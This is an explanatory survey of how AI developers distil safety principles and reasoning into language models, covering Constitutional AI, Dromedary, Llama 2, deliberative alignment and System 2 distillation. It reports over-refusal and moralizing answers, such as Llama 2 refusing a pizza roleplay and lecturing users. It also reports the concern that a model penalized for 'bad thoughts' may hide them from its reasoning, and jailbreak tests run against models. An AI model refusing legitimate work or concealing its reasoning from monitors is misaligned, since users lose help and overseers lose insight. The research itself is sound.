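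This stage starts with a model that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then tell the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply, and it writes in its critique that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When they ask it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, the model advises against the hacking and explains why. They repeat this cycle four times for each request, drawing one of the 16 principles at random each time. They then fine-tune a pretrained model on each request followed by its revised reply, leaving out the first reply, the principles and the critiques.

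This is context distillation with a different context for each example, which includes the teacher's own bad answer. The teacher can therefore correct a particular mistake, instead of having to avoid mistakes in advance as it would with a fixed prompt. The teacher had also been through RLHF and the student had not, so the student had more to learn from it than just the principles.

The researchers used 182,831 requests designed to provoke harmful replies. People had written 42,496 of them, and a model generated the rest. Four revised replies to each request made about 730,000 training examples. To keep the student helpful, they also trained it on two ordinary replies from the teacher to each of 135,296 other requests.

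Crowdworkers found the student more helpful and more harmless than the pretrained model. It was more harmless but less helpful than the unprompted teacher, which was an RLHF model. It was less helpful and less harmless than a model trained by RLHF for both qualities.

Bai and colleagues also tested which parts of the procedure mattered, scoring the revisions with a preference model for harmlessness:

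- The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. Later ones raised the harmlessness score further, while the score for pure helpfulness fell.
- Using more principles did not improve the score, though the researchers found that it made the revisions more varied.
- Writing a critique first helped small models but made little difference to large ones. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and the revisions were generally an improvement anyway.

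These results suggest that a general request to remove harmful content produced most of the effect and that the wording of the principles mattered less. But a single harmlessness score is a poor test of this, because it would differ little depending on which principle a model had followed. Anyone who wants a model to follow a detailed specification would need to test each provision separately.

The supervised stage was meant only to give reinforcement learning a better starting point. In the second stage, a model chooses which of two replies better fits a randomly selected principle. A preference model learns from these choices and from human judgements about helpfulness, then provides the reward for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. The resulting model was much more harmless than the supervised student and almost never evasive, although too much training led it to answer hostile questions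 by telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

In this second stage, the principles shape the model that judges the replies. Researchers have since used context distillation to train such judges. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* used it to train a grading model, discarding any assessment that mentioned the expert's comments. The paper found that giving the grader only the expert's written feedback worked as well as also including the expert's deliberation and score.

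### Dromedary: principles without human feedback

Constitutional AI needed to start from a helpful assistant, which Anthropic had trained with a great deal of human feedback. In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) tried to do without that feedback. They started from LLaMA-65B, a pretrained model from Meta, and used fewer than 300 lines of human writing, consisting of 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and five worked examples. They called the resulting assistant Dromedary.

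LLaMA first generated about 367,000 practice requests. Roughly a quarter came from a procedure that targets questions a model is likely to get wrong, such as those about future events or legal matters. LLaMA then answered the requests with the principles and worked examples in its prompt. In each worked example, the assistant writes "internal thoughts" before it replies. In one, a user asks who is president of the United States in 2025. The assistant writes in its thoughts that its knowledge ends in 2021 and cites the rules on helpfulness, candour and dated knowledge, then explains to the user that it cannot know.

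After filtering, the researchers had 258,878 pairs of requests and replies. They fine-tuned the original LLaMA on these pairs without the principles, examples or thoughts, a step they call "principle engraving". The model therefore had to learn which principles applied to a request without being shown the principles or the reasoning used to select them.

The engraved model gave very short answers and sometimes recited a passage from Wikipedia without addressing the question. Its answers were probably short partly because of the teacher's prompt. The principles and examples in that prompt took up about 1,800 tokens, most of LLaMA's context window, so the researchers limited the teacher's thoughts and reply to 256 tokens combined. The student didn't need the prompt, but it was trained on replies written under that limit.

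Sun and colleagues corrected this with a second distillation, "verbose cloning". They gave the engraved model a prompt that encouraged long, thorough answers, collected 358,777 of its replies, and trained a fresh copy of LLaMA on them without the prompt. The table shows the fraction of correct choices the models made on the 2021 comparison questions, then the fraction of acceptable answers they wrote for TruthfulQA.

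| Test | LLaMA-65B | After engraving | After verbose cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Helpful | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Honest | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Other | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| All comparison questions | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| TruthfulQA: truthful | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| TruthfulQA: truthful and informative | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

Most of the gain on the comparison questions came from harmlessness, where the improvement was about ten questions out of roughly fifty. Helpfulness and honesty each improved by one or two questions. On TruthfulQA, engraving made the answers much more truthful, but the share that were both truthful and informative rose only slightly, as one would expect from a model that had learned to say less.

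Verbose cloning reversed part of this. The wordier model did worse on several multiple-choice tests, which Sun and colleagues call a "verbose tax". On the comparison questions, the drop from 0.85 to 0.83 is only four or five questions out of about 220, so this test is weak evidence of a tax on its own. When GPT-4 compared whole replies, the final Dromedary did better than Alpaca and OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003, but worse than ChatGPT and Vicuna, a model trained on ChatGPT's conversations.

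Sun and colleagues also report that the engraved model outperformed LLaMA prompted with the principles, which would mean a retained share of more than 100%. They give no scores for the prompted LLaMA on the two tests above, so the size of the gain is unclear. Dromedary still occasionally violated its principles by making up information.

A second version, Dromedary-2, did not need verbose cloning. It started from Llama 2, which has a longer context window, and learned from better-structured worked examples. This supports the idea that the teacher's prompt made the first model terse, though the researchers changed the base model and the examples at the same time. Like Anthropic, the group then moved from imitating good answers to scoring them. Its next method, SALMON, put the principles into a reward model, also called a preference model.

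### Llama 2: distilling only where it helps

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Llama 2* how Meta used context distillation on a commercial scale to train a family of chat models. It was one of three safety methods, alongside fine-tuning on safe answers and RLHF with a separate reward model for safety. The researchers put a short "preprompt", such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", before a request, then trained the model on its own answer without the preprompt. They generated many preprompts from a template by varying adjectives such as "respectful" and "wise". They wanted to improve answers to difficult requests quickly, so that RLHF could improve them further.

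Annotators had sorted the dangerous requests by type of risk, so the researchers could also write a preprompt for each type with a template for the answer. The template for requests involving crime has the model address any immediate danger, refuse, and mention any legal alternatives. The safety reward model scored answers written with a general preprompt higher than those written without one, and answers written with a template higher still.

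A higher score did not always mean the model had followed the instructions. In one example, a user asks for a silly guide to convince someone that the moon landing was faked. Under the template, the model should refute the misinformation immediately and give evidence with sources, but it instead refuses, citing its "programming rules", and recommends fact-checking and critical thinking. The answer written with the general preprompt does say that the landing was not faked, but neither answer treats the request as a joke.

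### Why Llama 2 needed the restriction

Touvron and colleagues found that distilling a safety preprompt on ordinary requests for help made the model worse and led to more false refusals, in which a model declines a legitimate request because of an irrelevant safety concern. They therefore used the method only on adversarial requests, which annotators had written to provoke unsafe answers.

Even there, it could make a good answer worse. One user asks whether the Republican Party has an elephant as its symbol because its members are fat and lazy. The model without distillation says no and explains that the symbol comes from a cartoon by Thomas Nast, while the distilled model lectures the user about political stereotypes and body size and never mentions where the elephant came from. Another user asks why people think they like fried chicken. The original answer discusses several possible reasons,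 including a racial stereotype, while the distilled one mostly warns against making assumptions.

The preprompts explain this behaviour. One says that the user's question "has been flagged as unsafe". Another says that, when in doubt, it is better to point out what is problematic with the question than to say "I don't know". A teacher with these instructions looks for a problem whether or not there is one. The student then learns to treat the question with the same suspicion, without the preprompt that gave a reason for it.

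To limit the damage, the researchers used the safety reward model to score the answers written with and without the preprompt for each adversarial request. They added the answer written with the preprompt to the training data only if it scored higher. This filter kept the large improvements on requests that the model had handled badly and discarded many of the changes that made good answers worse.

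The filter could not have replaced the restriction to adversarial requests, because a safety score does not measure whether an answer is useful. In an example from a different experiment in *Llama 2*, a user asks the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invites her out for a slice. A version trained without safety data plays along, and its answer scores 0.58 for safety and 0.84 for helpfulness. A version trained on all the safety data refuses on the grounds that pizza opinions are not appropriate in a professional setting, and its answer scores 0.70 for safety and 0.04 for helpfulness. A filter that used only the safety score would have chosen the refusal. For the same reason, the filter could let through vague answers to adversarial requests when they score higher for safety.

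It is hard to tell how many false refusals distillation caused. As the amount of safety data in training increased, the false refusal rate rose from 0.006% to 0.05% on ordinary requests. On 210 requests that only sounded dangerous, such as one for a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas crack", it rose from 15% to 27%. These figures measure the effect of safety data in general. The evidence about distillation itself is the reward model's scores and a few examples, which show that the problem existed but not how common it was.

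Meta still used a safety prompt after distillation. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) points out that Meta ran all its evaluations of the chat models with a safety prompt, and later released that prompt as the default in its official code. Other researchers found that adding it made the models even safer. The low violation rates that Meta published for Llama 2 were therefore measured on a model that had been through all three kinds of safety training and also had a safety prompt.

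## What changes when the reasoning about the principles is trained in too?

Sun and colleagues deleted their teacher's "internal thoughts" before training Dromedary, and Meta trained Llama 2 on finished answers. A student trained this way sees an answer to one request and a refusal of a similar one, and has to infer the rule that separates them. In December 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI blamed this indirect learning for many safety failures, arguing that it uses data poorly and leads models to misjudge which requests to refuse. Models also had to respond instantly, even in difficult cases. Deliberative alignment addresses both problems by removing the specification from the prompt but keeping the reasoning about it in the training data.

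### One request through the pipeline

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained to be helpful, without any safety data. OpenAI also needs requests labelled by safety category, and a version of the specification tailored to each category.

Suppose one of the requests is "My sister isn't answering my calls. How can I track her phone without her knowing?" In this invented example, it would go through the following steps:

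1. The developers label the request "privacy" and put the privacy specification in the system prompt. It forbids help with secret tracking but allows advice on reaching someone who may be in danger.
2. The model writes reasoning traces and answers. In one trace, it notes that the user may be worried, cites the rule against secret tracking, and recalls that it may still offer other help. Its answer declines to explain the tracking and suggests calling her friends or asking the police to check on her. In another trace, it decides that worry justifies an exception, and its answer recommends a hidden app.
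3. A judge model, which also has the privacy specification, scores both attempts. The developers keep the first and discard the second.
4. The developers delete the system prompt, which leaves the user's question, the trace with its references to the policy, and the answer.
5. They fine-tune the helpful-only model on many examples of this kind.
6. In reinforcement learning, the model answers further requests without the specification. The same judge scores its answers against the specification, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

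The first five steps are context distillation, a name Guan and colleagues use in their introduction, which the Chinese-language commentary *LLMs之o3* reproduces. The sixth step goes beyond context distillation because the student learns from scores on its own answers and can improve on the examples it copied.

The judge sees the reasoning when it filters examples for the supervised stage, which trains the reasoning directly. OpenAI hides the reasoning from the judge during reinforcement learning because a model penalized for "bad thoughts" might learn to leave them out of its trace and still act on them. Reinforcement learning therefore affects the reasoning only through the answers it leads to.

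The teacher also has an advantage besides the text of the rules, because someone has already sorted the request into a category and given the teacher the rules for it. Nobody labels requests in advance when a model is in use, so a prompted model would need all the policies in its context and might miss the relevant instruction, as Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) note in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*. The student has to recognise for itself that a question about a sister's phone concerns privacy, then recall what the policy allows.

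### The contrast with Constitutional AI

According to OpenAI, Constitutional AI uses its principles only to produce training labels, so "knowledge of the specifications themselves is thereby lost to the model". This is true of the supervised stage, where the student trained only on the revised answers. For example, it would be trained on the question about the sister's phone and the polite refusal. It could learn the intended rule from many examples, but it could also learn to refuse most questions about finding people. A student trained by deliberative alignment is also trained on the reason for the refusal, and because the trace refers to the policy, it learns some of the policy's content.

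According to Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, Constitutional AI trained models to pick the best choice, while deliberative alignment trains them to think carefully before picking it.

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two public tests. StrongREJECT contains harmful requests, which the testers combine with jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safety training). XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Models that do better on one of these tests often do worse on the other, but o1 improved on both.

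This comparison is weak evidence of what the training method alone contributed, because o1 was a more capable model that reasoned before answering, and the models from other companies had learned different policies. Ablations, which remove one part of the training at a time, give better evidence.

### What each stage contributes

Guan and colleagues ran ablations on both stages. They concluded that the supervised stage gives the model a strong initial tendency to reason about safety and that reinforcement learning then refines this reasoning.

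*Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a related pipeline. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images and text, to reflect on its answers with a policy as a guide, and tested it against three kinds of jailbreak. The original model responded safely 43.9% of the time on average, compared with 81.6% after reinforcement learning alone and 90.2% after supervised training alone. The gap between the two methods was much larger on one attack, MML-M, where the model scored 59.5% with reinforcement learning alone, 90.5% with supervised training alone and 97.0% with both.

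Reinforcement learning probably does worse alone because it can only reward safe answers that the model already gives. Many of these pipelines use GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each request and scores each one relative to the group's average. If every answer in the group is equally unsafe, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from that request. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026), only 24% of the answers that Qwen3-8B sampled for harmful requests were safe. Adding supervision from safe reference answers raised this to 50% and cut the average error on safety tests from 5.2% to 2.4%. The supervised stage of deliberative alignment also gives the model safe answers to learn from before reinforcement learning begins.

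Some researchers prefer reinforcement learning. *Beyond SFT* (2025) argues that training on a model's own newly generated answers generalises better and depends less on carefully prepared examples. This is compatible with the ablation results if the model already answers safely often enough for the reward to reinforce those answers.

For context distillation, the most important comparison is between the trained model and one that simply has the specification in its prompt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise Analysis*, a consulting firm's summary of the OpenAI paper, reports that prompting with the specification was significantly less effective than the full training. The retained share, as the term is used here, would therefore be above 100%. But the full training also includes a round of reinforcement learning and a filter that removes the teacher's bad answers, and either could make the student better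 than its prompted teacher. The result therefore supports the pipeline as a whole but doesn't show whether removing the specification lost anything. Comparing the prompted model with a student that had only the supervised stage would test that.

### Encoded requests and other languages

Deliberation should help most with requests that don't look like the training examples, because the model can first work out what the user is asking. With the ROT13 request, o1 also identified the encoding as a probable attempt to get around the policy. A model that has to answer immediately would need to recognise the danger in the scrambled text.

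We can't tell from one transcript how often this works, though OpenAI also reports "strong generalization" to safety scenarios outside the training distribution. The blogger thezvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, was impressed by the jailbreak results but pointed out that people had designed those jailbreaks for models without this kind of training. Attackers could now write requests that exploit the reasoning, for instance by arguing plausibly that the policy permits an exception.

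Other languages may be harder than ciphers. A model that reasons in the language of the request has to apply the policy in Thai or Swahili after learning it from English traces. BlueDot Impact's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* suggests that this mismatch weakens safety training, and that translating the reasoning traces as well as the requests fixes this. The translated traces may also improve the model's behaviour in English, because the model sees the same safety reasoning in many forms. BlueDot offers this as an interpretation of its results, not a proof.

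Training a model only on another model's answers can make it less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* fine-tuned three small open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 multilingual jailbreak prompts, and this compromised their safety. Because the experiment used answers alone, it can't establish whether including the reasoning would have helped.

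### Unsafe answers that resemble the original model's

OpenAI used the same model as teacher and student. Pathmanathan and Huang tried the method with seven reasoning models as teachers and six smaller or less capable models as students, which gave 42 combinations. The teachers had between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters and the students between 0.5 and 14 billion. The safety classifier Llama Guard filtered the teachers' answers.

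Larger teachers gave safer answers but did not reliably produce safer students, even after reinforcement learning. Small teachers also damaged the students' other abilities more. The most capable student, Qwen 2.5 14B, lost between 48% and 57% of its performance on general tests when it learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. A developer who distills a specification into the same model that wrote the traces avoids this problem.

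The students' remaining mistakes are more relevant to OpenAI's version of the method. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request. In a large share of the cases where a student had failed on a single try, more than half of the eight answers were safe. The unsafe answers still tended to come with reasoning in the teacher's style, so the students had learned to write reasoning about safety but not to act on it every time. Astral Codex Ten had raised the related concern that the method's written trace "isn't quite the model's true reasoning" and is better seen as a layer between reasoning and action.

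To find out where the unsafe answers came from, Pathmanathan and Huang compared each student with its own original version. For an answer to a request, they computed

D = (1/L) Σ_t D_KL( π_student(· | y_<t) ‖ π_original(· | y_<t) )

where y is the request followed by the answer, L is its length in tokens, and the two π terms are the models' next-token probabilities. D is low when the trained student and the original model make nearly the same predictions throughout. Unsafe answers had lower values than safe ones, so the student was behaving more like its untrained self when it gave them.

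The two kinds of answer separated more clearly in the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. Pathmanathan and Huang compared the activations of the student and the original model at the last token of an answer using cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. They then picked the answer with the lowest similarity from each set of eight.

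| How the answer was chosen from eight | Fall in successful attacks: DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Loss on maths questions | Loss on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own certainty | −46% | −76% | −87% | −6% | 6% |
| Largest D | 19% | 17% | 32% | 30% | 36% |
| Least similar activations | 28% | 31% | 35% | 8% | 11% |

The figures are averages relative to a single sampled answer, and a negative number means that successful attacks increased or ability improved. Choosing the answer the student was most certain about made attacks much more successful. After reinforcement learning, choosing by activations still reduced successful attacks by 22%, 35% and 48%, so reinforcement learning had not removed the problem.

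Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that unsafe behaviour survives from the original model. This is plausible, but the similarity measure would probably give the same result anyway, because the students had trained on many refusals, which the original models seldom wrote. Any refusal would therefore look less like the original model's output than an ordinary, compliant answer would. Selecting the least similar answer then favours refusals and unusual answers in general. That would explain the losses on maths and general knowledge, where the original model's way of answering was usually fine.

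Their results may also overstate the problem for a model like o1. The students had to learn to write long reasoning traces and apply a policy at the same time, whereas OpenAI's model could already reason. The training also used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so more of the old behaviour may have remained. Putting the policy back in the students' prompts would help show whether they had failed to remember it or could not apply it.

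### Letting the model look up the rules

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, question whether the specification should go into the weights. They argue that when every trace about a sensitive request contains a recited rule and ends in a refusal, the model learns to associate reciting rules with refusing, and then refuses harmless requests that merely seem related to a rule.

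Their alternative keeps the rules in a separate document, with 107 terms in 21 categories, and gives the model a tool for retrieving them. The model first considers whether the request carries any risk. If so, it can look up the relevant rules and use them in the rest of its reasoning; otherwise it answers directly.

The researchers trained this behaviour in two stages. They first collected examples from a much larger Qwen model with access to the tool, including some where it answered sensitive but harmless requests without a lookup. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a safe answer to a harmful request earned 1.5 points. On a harmless request, a safe answer earned 0.5 and helping the user earned another 1.0, so an unnecessary refusal earned only a third of the available reward. An answer scored zero if the model had invented a rule and pretended to have looked it up, which untrained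 models sometimes did.

During this stage, the models began to consult the rules too often. Lookups were more common in each group of sampled answers, so they had more influence on the update even when direct answers scored just as well. Wang and colleagues corrected for this by giving the rarer choice more weight. If six of eight sampled answers include a lookup, the simplest version of their formula gives each of those six a weight of 2/3 and each direct answer a weight of 2, so both kinds of answer have equal influence overall.

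The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. STAR-1 is a set of reasoning traces that another group wrote using explicit safety rules, much as in the supervised stage of deliberative alignment. Over-refusal is the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused. The last column leaves out one of the five over-refusal tests, OR-Bench-Hard.

| Qwen3-8B | Safe answers | Over-refusal | Over-refusal without OR-Bench |
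|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt or safety training | 68.9% | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| One-sentence safety reminder in the prompt | 84.2% | 12.7% | 5.7% |
| Lookup tool, no training | 96.6% | 22.7% | 10.5% |
| Trained on STAR-1 | 91.2% | 18.9% | 10.0% |
| Trained on STAR-1 with more harmless requests | 84.7% | 15.2% | 6.5% |
| Lookup tool, supervised training | 97.2% | 15.0% | 7.8% |
| Lookup tool, supervised training and reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 4.3% | 4.1% |

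Training on the rule-based traces made the model refuse more harmless requests, as Wang and colleagues argue, but so did giving an untrained model access to the rules. They found that models with rules in their prompts tended to match requests to prohibited categories that did not apply. A student trained on such a model's traces probably learns to do the same, in which case the over-refusal comes from the teacher rather than from removing the rules from the prompt.

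The lookup tool also doesn't explain most of the final improvement. After supervised training alone, the model with the tool was much safer than the model trained on STAR-1 with extra harmless examples, but refused harmless requests about as often. Reinforcement learning, which the STAR-1 models didn't have, then cut over-refusal from 15.0% to 4.3%, using a reward that explicitly favoured helping with harmless requests. Wang and colleagues report ablations that support both the tool and their weighting, but the comparison with STAR-1 alone could equally support adding reinforcement learning after training on distilled traces, as OpenAI does.

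The tests also favour the final model in two ways. Its harmless training requests came from the same collection as OR-Bench-Hard, where its over-refusal fell from 44% to 5%, and its advantage is much smaller without that test. A classifier from the Qwen3Guard family both supplied the safety reward and graded the results, so the model may have learned some of what that classifier scores highly. Pathmanathan and Huang also used one classifier for both purposes.

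The method loses much of the benefit of context distillation because the rules have to be available whenever someone uses the model. But a developer can edit the rules without retraining the model.

### Careful reasoning about a bad rule

A student that reasons well about its specification will also reproduce the specification's faults. thezvi compares deliberative alignment to telling someone to slow down and work out how to comply with a manual of regulations, which helps if the person shares your aims and the manual is right, but may make things worse otherwise. He also worries that a model that judges its own training examples will reinforce any mistake in the original setup, since people check the results only after training. A commenter on the post asked how a model should choose between an action with a small chance of breaking a serious rule and one that will almost certainly break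 a minor rule, which a list of prohibitions doesn't settle.

*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) similarly argues that rules that read like computer code can make a model too strict or brittle. In one example, an instructor preparing a cybersecurity assignment asks for sample attacks for students to try on a practice website. A model that applies a rule against attack code literally will refuse. The paper proposes training models to reason from past cases as well as rules, as judges do with precedents.

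OpenAI found this kind of brittleness in o3, which it had trained by deliberative alignment to decide whether to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes two requests for the same information, the electrical details needed to ignite a pyrogen (a material common in fireworks) from a distance. o3 fully answered the request that sounded like a technical exercise and refused the one that sounded more like a plan. In both cases its reasoning was consistent with a policy that depended on the user's apparent intent, which is easy to disguise.

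For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI kept the pipeline and changed what the teacher's prompt asked for. The teacher could now answer fully, give only general information that stays within the policy, or refuse and suggest an alternative. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing, so that the test became whether an answer would make harm materially easier. In reinforcement learning, the reward for an answer became

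reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 earns nothing, however useful it is. A flat refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1, while a safe answer that partly helps might earn 0.6.

OpenAI tested the change on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with two models that differed only in their safety training. The new version was safer on requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and about as safe on clearly malicious ones. When it gave a safe answer to a malicious request, its average helpfulness was more than a point higher on a four-point scale, largely because it offered alternatives where the older version had refused. The two models differed in both the supervised examples and the reward, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from distilling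 a better prompt.

Distilling reasoning about written rules has since become common. Wang and colleagues (2026) describe it as the prevailing way to train reasoning models for safety. Other researchers have used deliberative alignment to try to reduce covert behaviour and have compared it with midtraining. Anthropic also has Claude write training data based on its constitution.

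## Can deliberation be compressed into an answer given without reasoning?

A student trained by deliberative alignment still writes out its reasoning before each answer. Some researchers have tried to remove that step by training a model to immediately give the answer it would otherwise reach by deliberating. If this worked for questions about values, the model's quick answers would reflect its most careful judgement. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, based iterated amplification, an early alignment proposal, on this hope.

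### Iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, a slow process that makes use of a model gives better answers than the model alone. Developers train the model to give those answers directly, build a new slow process around the improved model, and repeat. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines a simple version. Let M be a model and Amp(M) the procedure in which a person answers a question with M's help. Training then runs in a cycle:

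M₁ imitates Amp(M₀), M₂ imitates Amp(M₁), M₃ imitates Amp(M₂), ...

Suppose someone wants to know whether a 300-page contract is fair to a tenant, but the model can only answer questions about one page. A person splits a chapter into pages, asks the model about each and combines the answers into a judgement of the chapter. After training on many such judgements, the model can judge a chapter by itself, and a person can combine its chapter judgements into a verdict on the contract. In OpenAI's description of the method, humans likewise break up tasks slightly larger than the current system can handle. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for tasks too complicated for a person to evaluate directly and tested it on algorithmic problems.

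Christiano drew the usual analogy, to DeepMind's Go program, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). Given a position, AlphaGo Zero's neural network assigns each move a probability and estimates who will win. A search procedure uses the network to explore many possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Training shifts the network's probabilities towards the moves the search found, which gives the next search a better starting point.

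The cycle works only if the slow process is better than the fast model and the fast model can learn to imitate it. Both are true in Go, at least in part, although the trained network still plays much worse without search than with it. The rules of Go also determine who won, so bad search results eventually lead to lost games. Iterated amplification has no such external reward. If the person and the model make the same mistake in every round, training will teach the mistake. A commenter on Christiano's post thought making the distillation step safe was the approach's hardest challenge.

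How fast such a cycle could go depends on how much of the gain from deliberation the student retains. If deliberation adds 20 points to a model's score and the student retains half of them, the next round starts 10 points higher. The starting score doesn't rise at all if the student retains none of the gain, however large it was.

### System 2 distillation

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2024) ran the main early test of this kind of compression on language models. Psychologists call quick, automatic thinking System 1 and slow, effortful thinking System 2. The researchers say a model uses System 1 when it answers directly and System 2 when it writes any intermediate text first, even if that takes several prompts. They compare the training to learning a route to work, which a driver plans the first time and later drives without thinking about it.

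"Distilling System 2 into System 1" used Llama-2-70B-chat as both teacher and student. The teacher answered a pool of questions with a slow method that wrote intermediate text before each answer, and the researchers kept only the final answers. They filtered these for consistency, then fine-tuned the model to give them directly. No stage of training used an answer key.

The experiments covered four slow methods:

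- In Rephrase and Respond, the model restates the question in more detail and then answers the restated version.
- In System 2 Attention, it rewrites the question without opinions or irrelevant material and then answers.
- In Branch-Solve-Merge, which they used for judging replies, it lists criteria, scores the replies on each one separately and averages the scores.
- In chain of thought, it works through the problem step by step.

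The table shows each version's accuracy or, for judging, how often the model agreed with human experts about which of two replies was better.

| Task | Slow method | Direct | Deliberate | Distilled | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | Rephrase | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 469% |
| Tracking a flipped coin | Rephrase | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 93% |
| Trivia with a misleading opinion | Rewrite | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 122% |
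| Judging replies (OASST2) | Criteria | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% | 154% |
| Judging replies (MT-bench) | Criteria | 28.1% | 64.5% | 72.4% | 122% |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Chain of thought | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% | −1% |

In the tasks where distillation worked, the model probably had most of the required ability already, and the slow method removed an obstacle. The coin task is the clearest example. In a typical question, a coin starts heads up, neither of two people flips it, and the model must say whether it is still heads up. Adding a hint such as "Flip means reverse" raised direct accuracy to 66.8%, about half the gain from rephrasing. Much of the difficulty was therefore in understanding the question.

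In the trivia questions, a user might ask for the capital of Australia and add that it is probably Sydney. A model that knows the answer may still agree with the user. Rewriting the question removes the suggestion, and the distilled student learns to ignore the suggestion when it is present. On 50 questions with no misleading opinion, rewriting lowered accuracy from 73.8% to 69.3%, while the student reached 78.6%. These differences amount to only a few questions, but there is no sign that the student inherited the drop in accuracy that rewriting caused in its teacher.

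Judging replies is the task closest to alignment work, because developers use models as judges to filter training data and provide rewards. When the researchers swapped the order of the two replies, the direct model changed its verdict on 56.7% of OASST2 pairs and 80.9% of MT-bench pairs. Scoring the replies by separate criteria reduced this to 30.4% and 21.1%, and distillation reduced it further, to 12.2% and 9.1%. On OASST2, the student agreed with people more often than GPT-4 did, even when GPT-4 reasoned first (58.4% against 48.7%). MT-bench is a fairer test, because the student had trained on other examples from OASST2. On MT-bench, the student agreed with people slightly less often than GPT-4 with reasoning, which scored 73.8%. The student wrote four tokens per verdict, while scoring by separate criteria took about 2,100.

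### Filtering for consistency

On the last-letter task, the student is right 98% of the time, even though the teacher it learned from is right only 44.5% of the time. The student does better largely because it didn't train on everything the teacher wrote. Yu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question, kept the answer that won a majority, and discarded the question if none did.

Suppose a teacher gives the right answer 45% of the time and spreads its errors over many wrong answers, none of which it gives more than 10% of the time. The right answer has about a 26% chance of getting at least five of eight votes, while any particular wrong answer has at most a 0.04% chance. The filter would discard about three-quarters of the questions, but about 99% of the remaining answers would be right. Real questions differ in difficulty, so the questions it kept would also be the easiest for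 the teacher.

Without the filter, the last-letter student reached 87.5%, so filtering explains only part of the gain. The researchers also trained a student on the model's direct answers, filtered to keep those the model was confident in. That student reached 69.5%, more than half of the way from 30.0% to 98.0%, perhaps mostly by learning how to interpret the question and write the answer. Because so much of the gain was possible without deliberation, the retained share of 469% is a poor measure of how well deliberation compresses. In the coin task, training on filtered direct answers left accuracy at 54.5%, slightly below where it started, so the student there needed the answers from deliberation.

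Majority voting doesn't suit longer answers, which rarely match word for word. For the trivia questions, the researchers had the model read 20 of its own answers and compose the one most consistent with the rest. This raised accuracy on the misleading questions from 78.6% to 81.3%. For judging, they ran the slow method on each pair of replies in both orders and kept only the pairs where the same reply won both times. The remaining verdicts did not depend on the order, which probably explains why the student became more consistent than its teacher.

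### Why grade-school maths failed

GSM8K contains word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. Llama-2-70B-chat solved 52.8% of them when it worked step by step. After it was trained on 7,461 questions paired with only the final answers from that kind of work, it solved 7.1%, slightly fewer than the original model did when it answered directly with eight examples in its prompt. Wrong answers in the training data can't be the main reason, since 56.8% of the training answers were right. Sampling ten answers from the trained model and taking a vote only raised the score to 7.4%.

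A problem from *AgentArk* by Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) shows the difficulty. Cindy has 5 green eggs, twice as many blue as green, one fewer pink than blue, and a third as many yellow as pink. To find the total, a model has to compute 10 blue eggs, then 9 pink, then 3 yellow, because each number depends on the one before it. It can then add the four colors to get 27.

Nearly all current language models use the Transformer design, which passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, which limits how many dependent steps fit into the computation of one token. Training can teach a model to use its layers better, but it cannot add more of them. Writing down an intermediate result, such as "10 blue eggs", gets around the limit because the model can read the result in its input and start again from the first layer. *Chain of Thought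 Monitorability* (2025) concludes that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps in a Transformer has to pass through the written reasoning at some point.

This would explain why the results differ so much between tasks. Ignoring a user's opinion or the order of two replies doesn't require a long chain of steps, even if the slow method takes 2,000 tokens to do it, but solving a word problem does, and the written steps are part of the computation.

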